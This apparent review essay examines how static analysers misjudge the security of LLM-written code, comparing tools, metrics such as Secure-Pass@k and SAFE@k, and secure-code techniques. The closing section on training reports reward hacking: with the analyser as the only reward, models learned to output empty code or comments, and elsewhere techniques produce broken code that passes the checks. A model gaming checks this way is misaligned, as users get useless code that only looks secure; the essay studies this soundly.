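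CodeQL's reported 61% agreement with the reviewers doesn't fit the other figures in the same paper. With 20% of the programs flagged, 61% agreement would require a recall of about 26% and a precision of about 50%, which would make CodeQL's findings much less useful than they seem.

If precision and recall are known, the formula also works backwards. CyberSecEval's detector flagged 30% of answers on average. If its accuracy figures hold for all seven models, the insecure share was 30% × 0.96 ÷ 0.79, or about 36%. It would be convenient to apply a correction like this to any clean rate, but recall and precision belong to a tool on a particular set of programs. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on working programs that one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, had written for three benchmarks:

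| Benchmark | Clean rate | Secure according to the benchmark's own check |
|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 96.5% | 38.0% |
| BaxBench | 65.7% | 59.0% |
| RiskyPy | 10.4% | 54.5% |

With the same model and the same analysers, the clean rate is 58 points too high on the first benchmark and 44 points too low on the last. On BaxBench it is off by only 7 points, even though the analysers' findings there did not help predict whether an attack would succeed.

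### The same code under different analysers

Dai and colleagues ran three analysers on the same programs. One of their models was Qwen2.5-Coder trained with SafeCoder, which uses examples of secure and insecure code. On the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, a general programming benchmark, this model's clean rate was 99% with CodeQL, 75% with Bandit and 65% with Bearer. The security problem would look nearly solved to someone who used only CodeQL, even though Bearer flagged about a third of the programs.

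One type of finding can account for much of such a gap. Bearer flagged about 395 of these programs, and its most common finding was a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm (CWE-327), which it reported 200 times. If each occurrence was in a different program and those programs had no other findings, ignoring CWE-327 would raise Bearer's clean rate from 65% to 83%, well above Bandit's. The real effect is probably smaller, but readers can't tell from the clean rate how much of it depends on CWE-327.

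According to Lunghi and colleagues, Semgrep flagged 34% of the servers that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote for BaxBench, while Bandit flagged 0.8%. Semgrep's most frequent finding is that a server accepts outside connections, which the task requires. The model's clean rate is therefore 66% or 99%, depending largely on whether the tool checks that one network setting.

Analysers sometimes rank models and methods in different orders, which is a more serious problem than differing in the level of their scores. Dai and colleagues tested PromSec, a technique that revises the prompt until a tool such as Bandit reports no problems. With DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral, PromSec improved the code's score under Bandit but worsened it under Bearer. Bandit's more favourable result is unsurprising, because PromSec can use Bandit's own reports to guide its revisions.

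Some reversals between analysers are too small to mean much. With GPT-4o on BigCodeBench, PromSec raised Bearer's clean rate from 64.0% to 68.6% and lowered Bandit's from 74.8% to 74.5%. Bandit's decline is about three programs, so it is fairer to call that no change. On the researchers' security benchmark, GPT-4o scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-3.5 under Bearer but 1.0 point lower under Bandit. With about 1,200 tasks, chance could easily produce differences of that size.

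A clearer example is *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues, 2023), which compares several ways of getting a model to repair its own code and scores every version with both Bandit and CodeQL. In the simplest method, the model has to say whether the code has a security issue and fix it if so. Other methods give the model Bandit's report, either directly or after a language model has explained it in ordinary words. In FDSP, the paper's own method, the model uses the report to propose several solutions and tries them one after another. The table shows the share of GPT-4's programs that each analyser flagged on two sets of Python tasks.

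| Version of the code | LLMSecEval, Bandit | LLMSecEval, CodeQL | PythonSecurityEval, Bandit | PythonSecurityEval, CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.2% | 10.1% | 40.2% | 17.9% |
| Model asked to find and fix issues | 35.3% | 4.7% | 25.1% | 9.6% |
| Model writes its own feedback first | 24.0% | 7.4% | 24.8% | 8.7% |
| Bandit's report | 8.0% | 5.4% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| Bandit's report, explained | 7.3% | 5.4% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
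| FDSP | 6.0% | 6.7% | 7.4% | 7.7% |

On LLMSecEval, FDSP is the best repair method by Bandit's count, and simply asking the model to fix its code is the worst. By CodeQL's count, the simple request is best and FDSP is second worst. But LLMSecEval has only 150 tasks, so the gap between 4.7% and 6.7% is about three programs. On PythonSecurityEval, which has 470 tasks, FDSP is best and the simple request is worst by both tools' counts.

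The choice of analyser affects the size of the improvement more than the order. On LLMSecEval, FDSP reduced the number of programs flagged by Bandit by 84%, but the number flagged by CodeQL by only a third. On the larger benchmark, the reductions were 82% and 57%. Both tools show that FDSP helped, but their results imply very different levels of remaining risk. CodeQL's lower estimate of the improvement seems the better guide, because FDSP works from Bandit's reports.

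### What the tools count in C and C++

Shahid and colleagues mostly compared tools by the number of different CWE types they reported. When the models received an instruction to write secure code, that number fell from 37 to 29 with CodeQL, rose from 10 to 12 with Snyk Code and fell from 3 to 2 with Code Shield. So the instruction appears to have helped when judged by CodeQL or Code Shield, but to have made the code slightly worse when judged by Snyk Code.

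Counting flagged files gives a different result from counting types. Across the ten models, CodeQL flagged a total of 187 files without the instruction and 181 with it. Some models also wrote fewer files with the instruction, so the flagged share stayed at 22%. Code Shield flagged 36 files without the instruction and 43 with it, although it found fewer types. The number of types is a poor measure of how secure a model's code is, because a type counts once whether it occurs in one program or in fifty.

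The same comparison can't be made for Snyk Code because the row of vulnerable files in its table is almost certainly a copying error. The row is identical to CodeQL's, and it lists 28 vulnerable files for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model for which Snyk Code reported no findings.

The tools' results also differ most strikingly for Gemini. Without the security instruction, CodeQL flagged 34% of its files, the highest share of any model, while Snyk Code would rank it as the most secure. The results for Llama 2 were nearly the reverse. CodeQL flagged just 10% of its files, the lowest share, but Snyk Code found seven types of weakness, more than for any other model. Llama 2's low share is partly an artefact, because CodeQL skipped files that did not compile and Llama 2 had many of those.

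No CWE type appears in the findings of all three tools, but some of this disagreement may come from how the tools label flaws. In CodeQL's results, four types related to file paths (CWE-22, CWE-23, CWE-36 and CWE-73) have identical counts for every model, which suggests that a single rule is labelled with all four. That would inflate CodeQL's total of 37 types. For writing past the end of a buffer, CodeQL mainly uses CWE-120, CWE-787 and CWE-805, Snyk Code uses CWE-122, and Code Shield uses CWE-119 and CWE-120. Two tools could therefore flag the same line and still appear to disagree. Researchers would have to compare the findings by location to see whether this happened.

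### Combining analysers

Researchers can run several tools and flag a program if any of them reports something, or only if all of them do. In the data from Firouzi and Ghafari, requiring both CodeQL and Semgrep to flag a program gives a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.30. The clean rate is then 85%, even further from the true 61% than CodeQL's own. Flagging a program when either tool reports something catches slightly more insecure programs than Semgrep alone and gives a clean rate of 55%. Semgrep's own clean rate of 60% is closer to the true rate than either combination, but only by luck.

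The published rates also allow a rough reconstruction of how the 1,080 programs divide up:

| Flagged by | Programs (approximate) | Share insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Both tools | 165 | 76% |
| Semgrep only | 270 | 37% |
| CodeQL only | 50 | about a third |
| Neither | 595 | 30% |

Of all the programs, 39% were insecure. A finding from only one of the tools barely changes that probability for a given program, but a finding from both is worth taking seriously. If neither tool reports a finding, the chance of a weakness falls only to 30%.

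The absence of warnings from both tools would be stronger evidence that a program is secure if the tools made independent mistakes. CodeQL missed 66% of the insecure programs and Semgrep missed 46%, so independent misses would overlap on 0.66 × 0.46 = 30% of them. The actual overlap was 42%. The tools tend to miss the same programs, as one would expect if the weakness lies in a missing check or depends on information outside the file.

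Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, give examples of weaknesses that both Bandit and CodeQL missed. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answer 424 Python tasks from CyberNative under different prompts, and they counted a program as weak if either tool flagged it. When they read some of the programs that both tools had passed, they found SQL queries that users could control, password comparisons whose running time could leak information, and interactive Python consoles that let users run any code. They don't report how common these weaknesses were.

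The same study shows that a second tool may add little. Under one structured prompt, Bandit flagged 244 of Llama's 335 usable programs, or 72.8%, and the published share for Bandit and CodeQL together is the same. Under Llama's other three structured prompts, the combined share is at most one point higher than Bandit's alone, so CodeQL added no more than three programs each time beyond those Bandit flagged.

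Dai and colleagues likewise count a program as secure only if CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer all pass it. Of GPT-4o's working BigCodeBench programs, 62% met this standard. Bearer on its own passed 64% of all GPT-4o's programs, working or not. The comparison is rough because the two percentages cover different sets of programs, but the tool with the most findings again seems to determine most of the combined score.

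Complete agreement between analysers can still be misleading. On RiskyPy, Bandit and Semgrep each flagged 90% of the programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, and the results published by Lunghi and colleagues imply that the two tools passed exactly the same working programs. However, the benchmark's AI judge rated about half of the flagged working programs safe. Bandit and Semgrep have similar rules for the most common patterns in these tasks, such as `eval`, `pickle` and certain ways of starting other programs or reading XML. If a shared rule is too strict, both tools raise the same false alarm, and the second tool's result confirms only that the pattern is present.

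A second analyser is most useful when it works differently from the first, for example a data-flow tool alongside a pattern matcher. Even then, researchers should publish each tool's results separately, because readers can't tell from a combined score which tool produced each result.

### Which comparisons survive

A biased score can still be useful for comparisons, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still shows correctly who is heavier. A clean rate can be used this way if the analyser biases it by the same amount for both groups of programs being compared.

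Precision is awkward for this purpose because it changes with the share of insecure programs even if the tool's behaviour stays the same. It is easier to use the false-alarm rate, the share of secure programs that the tool flags. The flagged share is then

flagged share = false-alarm rate + insecure share × (recall − false-alarm rate).

If recall and the false-alarm rate are the same for both groups, and recall is the higher of the two, the group with more insecure programs will have the larger flagged share, apart from chance. The analyser then ranks the groups correctly but understates the difference between them, because the true difference is multiplied by recall minus the false-alarm rate. In the data from Firouzi and Ghafari, Semgrep's recall was 54% and its false-alarm rate about 32%, so the multiplier is about 0.22. A new prompt that made ten more programs in every hundred secure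 would raise Semgrep's clean rate by only about 2.2 points, and CodeQL's by about 2.3. Two random sets of 1,080 programs could easily differ by that much by chance, so a substantial improvement might go unnoticed.

On BaxBench, the analysers flagged 32% of the exploitable servers written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and about 36% of its other servers. If these rates stayed fixed, a set with fewer exploitable servers would get a slightly worse score.

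Small changes in the tool's accuracy can also look like changes in security. Suppose 39% of each of two models' programs are insecure, but Semgrep catches 54% of one model's insecure programs and 44% of the other's. The second model's clean rate would be 3.9 points higher, which is more than the effect of the ten-point improvement above. This could happen just because the second model more often uses a library that Semgrep's rules don't cover.

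Something like this may have happened on RiskyPy, where Lunghi and colleagues gave three models the same 73 tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash had by far the lowest clean rate, with 10% of its working programs clean, against 25% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 23% for Qwen2.5-72B. But the AI judge ranked it first, rating 54.5% of its working programs secure, against about 43% and 42% for the Qwen models. The judge's order could also be wrong, because there are few tasks and the judge can make mistakes. On SecEvalPlus, the clean rates and the security tests put the three models in the same order, although the gap between the best and worst models was less than 3 points in clean rate and 25 points in the security tests.

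The most trustworthy comparisons use the same analyser, settings and tasks to score two versions of one model that differ in a way unrelated to the analyser. Large score differences are more reliable than small ones. If one version is given the analyser's findings, the difference is no longer unrelated, because the model may learn to avoid just the flaws the analyser can detect.

Comparing scores also requires comparable programs. With a minimal prompt, GPT-4o produced usable code for only 86 of the 424 tasks that Urmi and colleagues gave it, and Bandit flagged 69% of these programs. With a more detailed prompt, it answered 380 tasks and Bandit flagged 76%. GPT-4o had refused most tasks under the minimal prompt, and those it answered may have been less risky, so the detailed prompt may not have made the code less secure. Urmi and colleagues therefore left the minimal prompt out of their security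 comparison.

Their other GPT-4o results depend on which findings count. The share of programs with any finding fell from 76% with the first structured prompt to 72% with the one that warned of malicious users. Between the same two prompts, the high-severity share of Bandit's findings fell from 20.8% to 13.6%, while the low-severity share rose from 32.0% to 43.5%. A clean rate that ignored low-severity findings would probably have shown a larger improvement for the same programs.

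Absolute statements are the least reliable, and a clean rate of 90% in one paper can't be compared with 80% in another that used different tools or tasks. Researchers who need an absolute figure can get one by reading a random sample of each model's flagged programs and another of its clean programs. The share of all programs that are insecure is the flagged rate times the proportion of sampled flagged programs found insecure, plus the clean rate times the proportion of sampled clean programs found insecure. For CodeQL on the GPT-4o programs, that is 20% × 67% + 80% × 32%, which gives the true insecure share of 39%.

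## Code that passes the analyser because it does not work

A sample of hand-checked programs can correct a clean rate for missed weaknesses and false alarms, but it can't show whether the programs do what the user asked. Consider a third version of the account function from the SQL injection example:

```python
def find_account(request, name):
    return None
```

This function never sends a query, so no visitor can tamper with one. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL correctly report nothing, and a human reviewer looking for SQL injection would also label the function secure. The function is still useless because it never finds an account.

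Programs that crash can pass the analyser for a similar reason. A call to a method that doesn't exist usually doesn't trigger a security rule. The analyser may not run its rules on files with syntax errors, and a scoring script that only counts findings would record those files as clean.

A technique that makes a model write less code or worse code can therefore raise the clean rate. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an empty program could earn the full reward.

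### Two datasets, two good scores

Researchers who propose a technique for safer code usually check that the model can still program, but often on different tasks from those they use to measure security. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), a short critique of the field, describes how several well-known techniques were tested. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the developers measured security with CodeQL on about 60 scenarios, each built around a type of weakness. They measured function on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises with unit tests, and for SafeCoder also on MBPP, a similar set.

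Most security datasets have no unit tests, according to Dai and colleagues, and exercises like those in HumanEval are so simple that nearly all solutions are secure. If function were scored on HumanEval and security on a separate dataset, a model that solved every HumanEval exercise but returned `None` whenever a task involved a database, a file or a password would get top marks for both. No real technique is this bad, but separate scores can't rule out a milder version of the problem.

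The CodeGuard+ paper, which presents another technique, tested the same programs for both security and correct function. For SVEN, it found that 71.9% of the programs were secure but only 29.1% were both secure and working, as quoted in the critique by Tessa and colleagues. SVEN may not have caused the whole gap, because a weak model fails many tasks with or without a security technique. The result needs to be compared with that of the unmodified model on the same tasks.

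### Secure-Pass@k and SAFE@k

The joint rate counts a program only if it both works and is secure. CodeGuard+'s developers call their version Secure-Pass@k, where k is the number of attempts the model gets. Researchers generate n programs for a task and count the number b that pass all unit tests and have no detected weakness. Then

Secure-Pass@k = average over all tasks of [1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)],

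where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen programs include none of the b good ones. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, give this formula for func-sec@k, which is the same measure with security tests as the detector.

For k = 1, the formula reduces to b/n. If 2 of 10 programs are good, Secure-Pass@1 is 20%, but Secure-Pass@5 is 78%. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five programs is secure.

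Dai and colleagues find Secure-Pass@k too strict, because a program that lacks one simple line gets no credit. They propose SAFE@k, which gives partial credit for function:

SAFE@k = (1/k) × sum over the k programs of s × (e^p − 1) / (e − 1).

Here s is 1 if the detector reports nothing and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of unit tests the program passes. A program with no reports scores 1 if it passes every test, 0.71 if it passes four out of five, 0.38 if it passes half, and 0 if it passes none. SAFE@k averages the scores of the k programs, so extra attempts don't automatically raise it as they do with Secure-Pass@k.

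An invented example shows what each measure hides. Three models each write one program for each of ten tasks:

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, passes all tests | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Clean, passes four of five tests | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Clean, passes no tests | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Flagged, passes all tests | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean rate | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Secure-Pass@1 | 40% | 30% | 40% |
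| SAFE@1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Secure-Pass@1 ranks Y last and does not show that seven of Y's programs are almost finished. SAFE@1 ranks Y first, but does not show which test those programs fail. A score of 0.80 seems fair if they fail only because of the wording of an error message, but the programs may be worthless if the failed test is the only one that checks the main output.

Neither measure distinguishes X from Z, although the difference matters to users. Z's six empty programs fail immediately, so the user will notice. X's six flagged programs work, so the user may well deploy them with their weaknesses.

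A third option is to measure security only among the programs that work. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses this measure alongside Secure-Pass@k. The measure would give X 40% and Z 100%, which rewards Z for failing on six tasks. The paper recommends optimising the joint rate. It treats a high security rate with a low pass rate as a hint that the model's programs run but do nothing, for example because they contain only comments.

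The detector's mistakes also affect both Secure-Pass@k and SAFE@k. If the analyser misses a weakness in a working program, the program counts as a full success. Lunghi and colleagues instead use each benchmark's own security check to calculate their joint rate, the "combined rate". They divide by the total number of tasks so that a missing or broken answer counts as a failure.

### Four techniques for safer code

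Dai and colleagues tested four techniques that intervene at different points.

- SVEN trains a prefix, a short sequence of numerical vectors that goes in front of the prompt and steers the model towards secure code. A second prefix steers it towards vulnerable code.
- SafeCoder changes the model's weights by fine-tuning. Its training data combine 465 security examples, covering 23 CWE types and six programming languages, with ordinary instruction-following data.
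- CodeGuard+ leaves the weights alone and changes decoding, the step that chooses each next piece of text, to favour secure code. It also adds hints to the prompt, such as an instruction to use the function `snprintf` to avoid buffer overflows.
- PromSec, the loop that revises the prompt in response to an analyser's findings, needs no access to the model's internals. In each round, a separate neural network repairs a graph representation of the flagged code, and the language model turns the repaired code into a new prompt.

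PromSec's design most directly encourages broken code, because its loop stops once the analyser has no more findings. Its developers checked whether the new code still worked partly by measuring how similar its graph was to that of the old code, but a program can closely resemble a working one and still crash. They also ran a subset of the programs on random inputs, and all 20 tests passed.

### Security and function on the same programs

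Dai and colleagues applied the techniques to five small open models, including CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They also applied PromSec to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. BigCodeBench had unit tests for its 1,140 tasks. SecCodePLT lacked suitable ones, so the researchers asked a language model for test inputs and ran the benchmark's reference solutions to get the expected outputs. This produced an average of 7.5 tests for each of 1,201 tasks. The researchers counted a program as secure only if it passed CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer.

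On BigCodeBench, every technique except CodeGuard+ clearly lowered the joint rate compared with the unmodified models. PromSec more than halved it for Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. CodeGuard+ raised the joint rate for CodeLlama and Mistral but lowered it for DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder. CodeGuard+ also had an advantage, because the researchers chose its constraints based on the weaknesses the analysers had found in the unmodified model's answer to the same task, which a user normally wouldn't know in advance.

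The exact figures for the two commercial models, before and after PromSec, are as follows:

| | Passes all tests | Secure-Pass@1 | SAFE@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, BigCodeBench | 50.8% → 31.7% | 32.2% → 24.5% | 0.44 → 0.38 |
| GPT-4o, BigCodeBench | 60.4% → 46.2% | 37.7% → 35.6% | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5, SecCodePLT | 5.7% → 6.0% | 3.1% → 3.2% | 0.10 → 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, SecCodePLT | 8.7% → 7.3% | 4.0% → 3.5% | 0.11 → 0.12 |

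The first row shows how misleading a separate security score can be. For the same GPT-3.5 programs, PromSec raised Bearer's clean rate from 64% to 73% and Bandit's from 75% to 85%. Someone who looked only at these rates would conclude that PromSec worked. Even among the programs that passed their tests, the clean share rose from 63% to 77%. But there were far fewer such programs, so the number that were both clean and working fell from 367 to 279. (The paper's text says that SAFE@1 fell by 28%, but its own figures give 14%.)

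The SecCodePLT results are too close to zero to be strong evidence about PromSec. The drop in GPT-4o's joint rate amounts to about six programs, and SAFE@1 rose. Dai and colleagues blame the low pass rates on the difficulty of the tasks. The tests might also contribute, since a sensible program can fail them by handling an unusual input differently from the reference solution.

### What happened to the broken programs

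To find out why fewer programs worked, the researchers read every case on BigCodeBench in which the unmodified DeepSeek-Coder had written working but insecure code and a technique had turned it into broken code that no analyser flagged. The published percentages imply that the unmodified model had written 146 working but insecure programs. Each technique broke between 20 and 69 of them in this way.

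| | SVEN | SafeCoder | CodeGuard+ | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 69 | 20 | 31 | 63 |
| Removed the code with the weakness | 75% | 60% | 68% | 92% |
| Nonsense output | 9% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Code for something else | 0% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| Still vulnerable, but analysers missed it | 3% | 25% | 3% | 0% |
| Other, such as missing imports | 13% | 15% | 10% | 0% |

By far the most common explanation is that the code with the weakness was gone. One task asked for a function that creates files containing random numbers and resets the cursor in each. The unmodified model's function passed all its unit tests, but it created a directory from an externally supplied path without checking it, and two other lines had similar problems. Dai and colleagues classify this as path traversal (CWE-22), in which an attacker chooses a path outside the intended directory. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote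 only the imports and the function's declaration, so the result was useless. Whether the original was really vulnerable depends on who supplies the path, as with the backup script.

These categories cover only the initially insecure programs from one model on one benchmark. The techniques broke even more programs that had originally worked and had no findings. DeepSeek-Coder had written 222 such programs. With SVEN, 132 of them stopped working but still had no findings. The same happened to 63 with SafeCoder, 88 with CodeGuard+ and 155 with PromSec.

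Deleting risky lines can't easily explain these losses, since the analysers had found none. In PromSec's case, a program without findings shouldn't need a repair. The technique may have rewritten the prompt anyway and lost part of the task, or a second attempt may have turned out worse. Dai and colleagues did not inspect this group. A general loss of programming ability seems a better explanation for much of the damage, at least for SVEN and SafeCoder, which change how the model responds to every prompt.

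With CodeGuard+, 80% of StarCoder's working but insecure BigCodeBench programs became programs that passed the analyser but no longer worked. This figure deserves little weight because the group may have been very small. The rates for SVEN and SafeCoder in the same group are 40% and 0%, and since all three rates are multiples of 20%, they suggest that the group may have contained as few as five programs.

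Some programs also gained vulnerabilities or analyser findings. Qwen2.5-Coder safely used a data-handling library to copy an Excel sheet to a new file. With CodeGuard+, it pasted the two file names into a shell command, which allows command injection if an attacker controls either name. On SecCodePLT, 24% of DeepSeek-Coder's clean, working programs still worked after PromSec but had analyser findings, although this appears to be only 10 out of 41.

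### Do analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times?

In January 2026, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues reported in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. They tested SVEN on CodeGen models, SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B and PromSec on GPT-3.5, using tasks from CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark whose unit tests check both functionality and security. For SVEN and SafeCoder, they generated ten programs for each of 67 completion tasks, counting missing answers as failures. They also checked every program with CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o.

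| Share of expected programs | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Clean according to Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Unit tests: secure and working | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Unit tests: insecure or wrong | 27.6% | 33.4% | 26.7% |
| Unit tests: doesn't run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

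The headline comes from dividing the first row by the fourth, which gives 11.4 for SVEN, 21.6 for SafeCoder and 7.4 for PromSec. But the first row is a security rate, while the fourth is a joint rate for security and functionality. Even an analyser that recognised every weakness would seem to overestimate security by this method, because it would still pass a harmless program that crashes.

The table allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from broken code. With PromSec, CodeQL passed 98.5% of the programs, but only 40% ran, so at least 58.5 of the 98.5 percentage points come from programs that didn't run. For SVEN, the minimum is 33 of 66 points, and for SafeCoder it is 28 of 65.

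A fairer ratio would include only programs that run. For PromSec, between 38.5% and 40% of all expected programs ran and passed CodeQL, depending on which programs it flagged, and 13.3% passed the unit tests. The ratio is about 3 instead of 7.4. The same calculation gives a ratio between 3.5 and 5.8 for SVEN and between 9 and 12 for SafeCoder.

These ratios are still large, but they don't measure only missed weaknesses. Tessa and colleagues count a program as insecure if it fails either a security check or a functional one, so some of these programs may be wrong without being unsafe. *Toward Secure Code Generation* describes a version of CodeSecEval that has 255 tasks, with functional tests and tests for particular vulnerabilities. Separate results for each kind of test would show how much of the remaining gap is due to CodeQL.

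The abstract also says that 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs don't work, but this understates the problem because the table shows that these are shares of all expected programs. Among the programs that CodeQL passed, 50% to 69% didn't run for SVEN, 44% to 57% for SafeCoder, and about 60% for PromSec.

Another set of results in the paper can't be correct as described. Tessa and colleagues report a "consensus" rate, the share of programs that pass CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the unit tests. This rate can't be higher than the unit-test rate, yet the consensus rates are 7.0%, 10.2% and 15.5%, and the unit-test rates are 5.8%, 3.0% and 13.3%. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the consensus rates almost exactly match GPT-4o's verdicts, so the calculation may have left out the unit tests. The unit-test rates are safer to quote.

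The study also can't show that the techniques broke the code, because this part of it has no results for the unmodified models. This matters particularly for SVEN. Without SVEN, the mid-sized CodeGen model solved only 14.0% of HumanEval exercises on its first attempt, compared with 11.7% with the secure prefix. A model this weak would probably have written many broken programs for CodeSecEval even without SVEN. The comparison by Dai and colleagues is better evidence because they ran each model with and without the techniques.

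Examples from Tessa and colleagues show that code can be broken to very different degrees. In one, PromSec produced a function that treats a web request as a dictionary and calls a method that the request doesn't have. It crashes on its first substantive line, but CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated it secure. In another, the task was to write a function called `create_private_key`. PromSec produced a script that creates a suitable key and prints it, but never defines the function. The script fails completely because the tests need that function. SAFE@k would also give it zero, although a programmer could repair it in a minute.

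### Newer and stronger models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or several years old, and stronger models may be less affected. With PromSec, 70% of DeepSeek-Coder's clean, working BigCodeBench programs stopped working but stayed clean, compared with 31% for GPT-3.5 and 17% for GPT-4o. This is only one technique, and Qwen2.5-Coder did slightly worse than DeepSeek-Coder, but the order fits the idea that models that are better at coding are less likely to break working programs.

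Recent models also write broken code much less often. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks that runs each program against functional tests and an attack. The share of programs that worked rose from 69% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at most 6% of the newer model's programs could look secure only because they fail. Another 28% of its programs worked but were insecure. Among the newest flagship models from seven companies, this share was lowest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 13%.

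The same pattern is stronger in larger tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI coding agents 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding much of a project. The task descriptions never mentioned security. Depending on the model, 74% to 91% of the results worked, but only 16% to 25% both worked and were secure. Of 2,700 attempts, 1,773 produced working code that failed the security tests, and only 40 produced code that passed the security tests but didn't work.

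That last number is small partly because the benchmark is designed to keep empty programs from passing. Its security tests have to reach the running program the same way the functional tests do, and a test that can't run counts as failed. The benchmark also excludes tasks on which an agent that did nothing passed the security tests. An analyser might well pass more of the broken programs, but only about 13% of the attempts failed the functional tests or had no score, so broken code could not raise the clean rate by more than that.

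Neither study used SVEN, SafeCoder, CodeGuard+ or PromSec, so the effect of these techniques on current models remains uncertain. The first three need access to a model's weights or decoding, which companies don't normally give to outside researchers.

Wu and colleagues tested a much simpler intervention, a sentence asking the agent to write code that works and is free of plausible vulnerabilities. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate from 25% to 46%, while the share of working programs fell by only 1.5 points. The joint rate also rose by about 16 points for Qwen3.8-Max and 17 for GLM-5.3, and both models' share of working programs rose slightly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's joint rate rose by only one point, and its share of working programs fell by three. At least for some strong models, then, asking for secure code doesn't have to reduce the share of programs that work.

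*RealSec-bench* (2026) tested five popular language models on tasks from real code repositories. General security guidelines in the prompt often led to code that did not compile, and they did not reliably prevent vulnerabilities.

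## Static analysers as rewards in training

A useless program that passes the analyser does more harm in reinforcement learning than in an evaluation, because the model is rewarded for writing it. Training that rewards passing an analyser therefore has to give working code a higher reward than no code.

Few groups have published such rewards, and *From Evaluation to Optimisation* (2026) describes reward-driven training aimed at security as scarce. One attraction is that the analyser runs during training, when no user is waiting for an answer. In Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, university teams attacked and defended coding models. The rules banned static analysers while a model was answering and allowed 45 seconds per answer. Naik, Xie and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University instead used an analyser's verdicts to train a model that repairs code (*Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*).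 DeepSource, a vendor of code analysis tools, is building training environments for AI labs in which its own analyser supplies most of the reward.

### REAL: a detector combined with unit tests

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed experiment in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They used their method, REAL, to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

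Yao and colleagues wrote their own detector because CodeQL was "unexpectedly ineffective" on their main benchmark, an extended version of SecCodePLT. Their detector covers 18 CWE types, mostly with the kind of taint analysis that catches the unsafe account function. It first rewrites the program so that each variable is assigned only once, which makes it easier to tell an unsafe value from a cleaned one stored under the same name. It doesn't distinguish between different calls to the same function, but they consider this good enough for short, self-contained programs.

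The detector is also cautious about recognising sanitisers and tends to warn in unclear cases. Yao and colleagues chose this to push models towards code that is easy to reason about. But some secure programs probably lose their reward because the detector can't confirm that they are secure.

The reward has two parts. The quality reward is 1 if the detector reports nothing and 0 otherwise. The function reward is the share of unit tests that the program passes. The total is

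reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × function,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. A program that can't run receives −1 instead. The paper's overview describes the two parts as averaged, which means α = 0.5 and gives the following rewards:

| Program | Quality | Function | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, passes all tests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, passes half the tests | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Flagged, passes all tests | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
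| Empty, but counts as runnable | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cannot run | – | – | −1 |

An empty program can earn either as much as a working insecure one or −1, depending on how the tests run. An empty Python file executes without an error, but a test that calls a missing function causes one. Either way, any clean program that passes even one test earns more, so the empty program is no longer the best answer.

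The weight α also determines how the reward trades passing tests against avoiding flags, and users may disagree about the right balance. A clean program that passes half its tests earns (1 + α)/2, and a flagged program that passes all of them earns 1 − α, so the clean program scores higher whenever α is above one third. This seems right for a web application that handles strangers' data, but somebody who needs a script for their own files might well prefer the flagged program.

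### What happens with only half the reward

Yao and colleagues added the function reward after early runs on CyberSecEval's prompts failed. With the detector as the only reward, the model learned to produce empty code or comments.

They later repeated the comparison systematically, training the same models with only the unit tests, only the detector, or both. The table shows results on the 164 test tasks in their version of SecCodePLT, where "clean" means that REAL's own detector reported nothing.

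| Reward | 0.5B: works | 0.5B: clean | 0.5B: both | 7B: works | 7B: clean | 7B: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.8% | 36.0% | 3.7% | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% |
| Unit tests only | 73.2% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| Detector only | 7.3% | 92.7% | 7.3% | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% |
| Both | 58.5% | 79.9% | 39.6% | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% |

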